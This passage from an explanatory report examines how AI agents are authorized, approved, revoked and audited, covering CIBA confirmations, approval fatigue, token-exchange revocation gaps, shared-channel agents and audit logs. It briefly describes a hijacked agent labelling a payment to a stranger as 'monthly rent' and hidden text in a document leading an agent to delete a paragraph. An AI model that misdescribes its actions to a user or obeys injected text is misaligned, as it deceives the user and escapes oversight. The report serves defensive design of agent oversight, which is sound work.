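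CIBA does not prevent all deception. If the description on the phone comes from the agent, a hijacked agent can describe a payment to a stranger as "monthly rent". The authorization server should therefore also show the recipient and amount that the permission will cover. Kasselman and colleagues say that CIBA may need further work for agents that require confirmation partway through a task.

The larger difficulty is that people stop reading. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds. If the analyst had to approve 300 of them and spent five seconds on each, that would take:

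300 × 5 seconds = 1,500 seconds = 25 minutes

South warns that people in this position will approve requests reflexively. The white paper describes scenarios but doesn't measure how quickly this happens. Reflexive approval would also make it harder to trace responsibility, because a log of 300 approvals doesn't prove that anyone considered the requests before approving them.

South would have the analyst or an administrator approve limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and let a policy engine enforce them. The agent would ask for approval through CIBA only when a request was unusual or risky. The analyst would then make fewer decisions, and each approval would be better evidence of what the analyst wanted. But nobody would review a harmful change that stayed within the limits.

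### When someone withdraws permission

If Alice cancels Planner's access, the authorization server can stop issuing tokens immediately. A service that checks a JWT's signature and expiry locally cannot detect the cancellation from the token. Under OAuth, the service can instead query the authorization server to check whether a token is still active, a procedure called introspection. Doing so on every request adds delay and makes the service dependent on that server.

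The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework notifies subscribed services of security events, such as the end of a session, a disabled account or a suspected stolen token. A service that receives a notification can close sessions, discard stored tokens, reduce the agent's permissions or check its policies again. AIMS requires recipients to enforce a revocation "without undue delay", but subscribing is optional, so a service that never subscribed may keep accepting a revoked token.

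Token exchange adds to the delay. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, and the standard has no general way to pass on a revocation. The sample tokens for delegation in RFC 8693 show the effect. The user's original token expires at 1441910060 and the new one at 1441913610, both in seconds:

1441913610 − 1441910060 = 3,550 seconds, or about 59 minutes

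An agent could therefore keep working for almost an hour after the token behind its access had expired. An authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the original. But if the original is cancelled early, the new token will keep working unless a signal or an introspection check stops it.

South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential when revocation signals may arrive late. A token that permits only five actions limits the damage even if the revocation spreads slowly. South also distinguishes revocation from removing the agent's identity altogether. If a company cancels a compromised agent's tokens but leaves its account and permissions in place, the attacker may be able to get back in.

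### Agents that serve a team

Delegation works best when an agent acts for one person at a time. South warned that an agent in a shared chat channel can reveal one member's data to another. The leak may not be visible in the log, which would correctly record that the agent acted for someone with the right to read the data.

To prevent this, the agent should use only information that everyone in the channel may see:

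usable permissions = member 1's permissions ∩ … ∩ member *n*'s permissions

In a large channel, that may leave very little. The answer also stays in the channel, where people who join later can read it.

Giving the channel's agent its own identity simplifies permissions, but tracing a request to a person then depends partly on the chat platform. The service can log the agent and the channel from a WAG assertion, but Carleton's example has no field for the person who typed the request. To find that person, an investigator needs the platform's message history and a way to match it to the service's log.

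### Agents that act for themselves

Some agents work without a current user, such as one that checks a company's servers every night. Kasselman and colleagues allow such an agent to obtain tokens on its own behalf, and Carleton designed WAG for this case. The field for the person the agent works for is then empty, and the log correctly records that the agent acted for itself.

Ibrahim and Li, by contrast, require every agent to work under a user's delegation. Each action can then be traced to a person, but the agent may stop working when that person changes jobs. Alternatively, a company can give the agent its own permissions and record someone who answers for it, as Microsoft does with its sponsors. This seems more practical for long-running agents if the company keeps a history of sponsors. A directory that shows only the current sponsor could lead an investigator to someone who took over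 the agent after the incident.

South notes that one agent can also switch between acting for a user and acting for itself. Its log therefore has to record which applied to each action, because the agent's name alone would not identify whom it was acting for.

### Logs that show an action but not its cause

Suppose Alice asks DocReader to summarize a document and correct a typo in it, and hidden text written by someone else leads the agent to delete a paragraph. The log correctly records the user, agent, permission and time, but the AIMS minimum has no field for what the model read, so a log that meets it may not show what caused the deletion.

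*Agent Auditing Architecture*, an IETF draft from May 2026, recognizes this gap and finds that existing logs often record isolated events and do not consistently show delegation or what the user intended. In its design, every participant keeps its own records and passes identifying information along with each request. An independent party can also keep a log, which would help if an attacker controlled the agent's records.

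To look for the cause of an agent's action, investigators would need the user's instruction, the documents and tool results the model received, and the model version. They could then remove a suspicious sentence from the input and run the agent again. This would give evidence but not certainty, because the same input can produce different actions. Keeping these records also creates a new store of confidential data, which may include the document the access rules were protecting.

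Signed instructions provide a more limited record. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an Intent Mandate that states the instruction and a Cart Mandate that approves a particular purchase. An investigator can compare both with what the agent bought. For purchases the user authorized in advance, however, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, which makes the record weaker evidence of what the user wanted.

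### Attribution and responsibility

Tracing a request to Alice shows that the agent used authority she had granted, but not that she is to blame for the result. In the deleted-paragraph case, those who might be to blame include the person who wrote the hidden text, the developer who let the agent edit while reading untrusted documents, the administrator who approved the connection, and Alice's employer.

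Ibrahim and Li base their idea of delegation on contract law, where one party passes a duty to another, who becomes responsible for performing it. But an agent has no legal standing of its own, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, so it cannot take on the duty as an employee or contractor can. Responsibility for harm depends on contracts, the law and what each person could reasonably have prevented. Kasselman and colleagues leave such criteria to each organization and jurisdiction. Logs can provide evidence, such as who approved the agent's access and whether anyone had tried to revoke it.

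Success in the technical task is easier to define, and a company could test it. Testers would run agents on tasks where they already know who requested each action, and include shared agents, chains of agents, requests to other organizations and hijacked sessions. Investigators who had only the logs would then try to identify the agent instance, the person or sponsor behind it, the approval it used and the reason for any change in access. The main result would be:

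trace rate = actions traced correctly on every point ÷ actions examined

The testers should count wrong names separately from missing ones, because blaming an innocent employee is worse than admitting that the logs are incomplete. They should also revoke some permissions during the test and measure how long services keep accepting the old tokens.
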